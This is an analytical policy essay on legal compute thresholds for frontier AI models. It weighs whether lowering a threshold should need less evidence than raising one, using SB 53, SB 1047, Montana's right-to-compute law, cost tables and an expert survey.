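Casper and his co-authors come closest to arguing that lowering a threshold should take less proof than raising one. They call the risk of unneeded paperwork from a registration duty "practically negligible" compared with the large-scale risks of AI.

How much less proof a legislature should need to lower a threshold than to raise it depends on the relative harm of the two errors. If missing a dangerous model is 40 times as bad as covering a safe one, covering a model is worthwhile when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. A legislature that accepts this ratio needs only modest evidence of danger to lower its threshold. To raise it, the legislature should have good reason to believe that fewer than 1 in 41 of the models it would stop covering are dangerous, which takes much more testing.

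The legislature uses the same 1 in 41 for raising and lowering the threshold, so it doesn't need a separate rule that favours lowering it. If it already includes the catastrophe in how bad a miss would be, it counts the same harm twice when it also accepts weaker evidence for lowering because a catastrophe would be so bad.

Lowering a threshold requires much stronger evidence when the duties it triggers are expensive. If audits and security work made covering a harmless model as bad as missing a dangerous one, lowering the threshold would be worthwhile only if more than half of the newly covered models were dangerous.

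### More proof for lowering

Martin Casado (2024) argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from the existing regulatory regime only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies that new rules might affect.

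The best argument for this position is fairness. A company can't recover what it spent on an unnecessary duty, and it can rarely prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If a legislature could lower a threshold on slight evidence, companies would have to pay because of a suspicion they had no practical way to disprove, and the expense would be hardest on small developers.

Montana has adopted a strict version of the principle. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any government restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises this as "a clear default of freedom". It is unclear whether a reporting duty restricts anyone's use of a computer. If it does, a state with such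 a law would need strong evidence to lower a compute threshold but none to raise it.

A narrower proposal would protect only open-source systems. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest that a law could generally exempt these systems and require a "heightened evidentiary burden" before covering them. For example, a regulator might have to show that the systems materially increase a specific risk, that a lighter rule would not be enough, and that the restriction is narrowly tailored. Arnold and Bernardo consider current open-source systems clearly beneficial on balance. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so waiting for strong proof is riskier for open models than for closed ones.

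Demanding more proof for lowering also wrongly treats the existing threshold as neutral. At the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, developers need about 20 times less compute to reach the same capability after three years. For a law about dangerous capability, leaving the threshold at 10^26 for three years is therefore like raising it 20-fold without having to prove that this is safe. Companies can answer that the same threshold also covers more models every year, though nobody has to show that the added models are dangerous.

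Legislators can also give small developers relief in other ways, such as an exemption based on revenue, and they don't always ask for evidence first. The revenue threshold for SB 53's heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in the legislature, and a California Assembly committee analysis attributes the increase to opponents' concerns.

### Equal proof in both directions

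The case for requiring the same proof to raise a threshold as to lower it is that no government gave much evidence for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Arnold and Bernardo compare thresholds to speed limits, where choosing 65 miles an hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary. If lawmakers chose 10^26 partly by guesswork, there is no special reason to keep it until somebody proves that 10^25 is better.

The view that raising and lowering a threshold should need the same proof seems to have no prominent advocate, but California's procedure is consistent with it. The statute reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions, and sets no separate tests for raising and lowering a threshold.

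Even a threshold that began as a guess can be worth keeping stable, because companies hire staff, sign contracts and plan training runs around it, and each change makes some of that work useless. This is a reason to want evidence for any change, and it applies equally to raising and lowering the threshold.

The more serious difficulty is that the same standard of proof can be harder to meet for lowering a threshold than for raising it. If the law requires testing above the threshold, results already exist for the models that a higher threshold would exempt, but not for those that a lower one would add. To correct this, the state would have to gather evidence about models below the threshold before anyone proposed a change.

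### A threshold that moves or expires by itself

Legislators could avoid arguing over proof every few years by writing future changes into the law. The Reason Foundation warns that a static threshold will become a worse indicator of the capability it was meant to identify and will need updating "time and time again". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold is intended to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. No state law contains a formula that would raise it. The EU's AI Act has no such formula either, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

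Later versions of SB 1047 had a partial formula for adjusting the threshold, since they covered a new foundation model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains, falling prices would in effect have raised the compute threshold. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million when a law takes effect, and the price of computation halves every two years. After four years, $100 million buys 4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10^26 is exempt. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a capability that first took 10^26 operations takes 1.6 × 10^24 after those four years. The effective threshold would then be about 250 times the compute needed for that capability.

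A formula that lowers the threshold as training becomes more efficient has a different weakness, because somebody has to choose the rate. The Reason Foundation uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, about half as fast as the 2024 estimate. The legislature would have to settle that disagreement when it passed the law, before there was any evidence from applying the law. A threshold set relative to the largest training run needs no efficiency rate, but it follows the frontier rather than a fixed level of danger.

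An expiry date also requires a default for when the legislature does nothing, and that default matters as much as the date because it determines who has to prove the case. If the duties lapse, people who want them have to win a new vote, whereas if the threshold drops to 10^25, people who want companies exempted have to win it.

Regular reviews with a stated purpose are a compromise, and Arnold and Bernardo recommend them. Under one of their sample clauses, a regulator would exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". The word "confidently" sets a standard of proof, because a regulator that was unsure would have to keep a model covered.

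### What the state learns from covering a model

A state may also find it easier to discover that it was wrong to lower a threshold than that it was wrong to raise one. When it lowers the threshold, developers of newly covered models have to send it reports and perhaps test results, from which it may learn that the change was unnecessary. Raising the threshold ends the reports on models that are no longer covered, so the state may never learn that the change was a mistake. This is an argument for lowering a threshold on weaker evidence and for being slower to raise one.

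Transformer made a related proposal in 2024. Regulators would set a threshold just above the current generation of models, test the next generation for dangerous capabilities, and raise the threshold if they found none. The case for raising it would then come from tests that the threshold had required.

An example shows how much the information can be worth. Suppose developers release 48 models a year between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and a state thinks it equally likely that 2 of the 48 are dangerous and that none are. Covering a dangerous model saves $2 million on average, and covering a harmless one costs $50,000. One year of testing reveals which possibility is true. The table shows the total benefit over five years.

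| Policy | If 2 of 48 are dangerous | If none are dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold at 10^26 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lower it for one year only | +$1.7 million | −$2.4 million | −$0.35 million |
| Lower it, then raise it again after a year if none are dangerous | +$8.5 million | −$2.4 million | +$3.05 million |
| Lower it and keep it there whatever the tests find | +$8.5 million | −$12 million | −$1.75 million |

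The evidence available at the start suggests that one year of coverage costs more than it saves. Lowering the threshold is still worthwhile because the state can use the results to decide what to do for the next four years.

That benefit disappears if the state will not or cannot reverse the change. If regulators ignore the reports or the legislature cannot agree to raise the threshold again, the state loses $1.75 million on average, as the last row shows. In this example, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the state has at least a 36% chance of reversing an unnecessary change. Reversal is possible, since the federal threshold lasted only 15 months, but President Trump was able to end it without a vote in Congress.

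Costs that a company can't recover also weaken the argument. If each of the 48 developers had to spend more than about $64,000 on new systems and staff in the first year, on top of the $50,000 per model, the average benefit would be negative even with a prompt reversal. Setting up a short report probably costs less than that, while setting up a security programme probably costs much more. Critics may also fear that the reports will lead to heavier rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from such information.

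The reports also have to be reliable. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, SB 53 gives California no systematic way to check whether developers comply (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law firm ZwillGen notes that from 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, which might reveal some of what developers leave out of their own reports.

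Covering a model also produces little information if the developer's duties are too narrow. Constantin notes that OpenAI itself revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, though the incident triggered no disclosure rule.

A government can also learn about a model by testing it, without covering it under a threshold, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. If a government will pay for such tests, it has less reason to lower a threshold just to get information. But testing a released model from outside doesn't reveal its total compute or any incidents during training.

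The argument for keeping a threshold low gets weaker as results accumulate. With the same costs, coverage stops being worthwhile when fewer than 2.4% of the models are dangerous. Finding no dangerous models in a year of sound tests on 48 models would not establish this, because the true share could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level. Establishing it would take about 121 models with no dangerous ones, or two and a half years of testing at that rate. If training efficiency improved during that time, the oldest results would be weak evidence about the newest models.

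A legislature that raises a threshold could still collect some information about the models it exempts from audits, by requiring a short report on them or testing a random sample. It would then need less proof that the change was safe, because it would have a way to find a mistake.

### Who should produce the evidence

Developers have the compute totals, the internal test results and the records of incidents that never became public. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews several proposals that would shift the burden of proof to developers for this reason. In one, a developer would have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system meets the regulator's standard. In another, developers would have to buy compliance services in a regulated market. The paper proves that such schemes can work fully for some kinds of rule but not for others.

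A burden of proof combines a duty to produce evidence with the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive, and a law can assign the two to different parties. For example, a state could require developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to confidentially share their compute totals and existing test results. State officials would still have to persuade the legislature that the results justified a lower threshold for audits. This would answer much of the objection that lowering the threshold is unfair to developers, because they would have to supply evidence but not prove that their models were harmless.

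If officials have to prove that a model is dangerous and developers have no duty to produce evidence, a company benefits from not testing its model, because the model stays exempt while evidence is lacking. A company that must prove its model is harmless to get an exemption has a reason to test it, but also a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to reveal danger. The state could reduce that problem by asking for the full record of each test and letting outside testers repeat some of them.

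The duty should be smaller for a small developer. Almost any company that trains a model with 10^25 operations can report its compute and pay for a few automated tests, but a start-up may not be able to run a laboratory trial with dozens of people. If the state needs a trial to decide where to set its threshold, it should probably pay for one, because the result would help it judge many companies' models.

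### What expert opinion can add

Lawmakers who lack data often ask experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the largest survey on this subject. They invited 379 people: 268 members of an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and 111 other AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

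| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
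| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts disagreed more about whether to define some thresholds by training compute than about any other statement. They also differed by employer on whether to use compute to select systems for scrutiny. Respondents from companies averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. The company averages for this and four other statements are all exact multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that the comparison included only about a dozen people from companies.

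The survey supports using compute as a filter more than it supports any particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether 10^25 was better than 10^26, or whether lowering a threshold should take less proof than raising it. They acknowledge that asking about compute thresholds may have suggested that such thresholds were desirable. The answers are also more than two years old. Respondents gave them in the weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, before most of the evidence about how such models weaken the link between training compute and capability was available.

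Expert opinion is more useful when experts estimate a specific quantity. Suppose a panel estimates that 4% of models between 10^25 and 10^26 are dangerous, and a regulator then tests 48 of them and finds none. If the regulator gives the panel's estimate as much weight as tests of 25 models, of which 1 was dangerous, the combined estimate is 1 in 73, or 1.4%. If it gives the panel ten times that weight, the combined estimate is 10 in 298, or 3.4%. With a break-even point of 2.4%, the regulator would have reason to cover these models only under the second estimate.

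The regulator therefore needs a reason for the weight it chooses. It could ask the panel to predict how many of a group of models will complete a simulated attack, then run the test and compare the results. Experts who had predicted such results well would deserve more weight on similar questions about hacking. Their record would be weaker support for their views on biological weapons, where few trials exist to check them. It would not give them special authority over how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which depends partly on what society is willing to risk.
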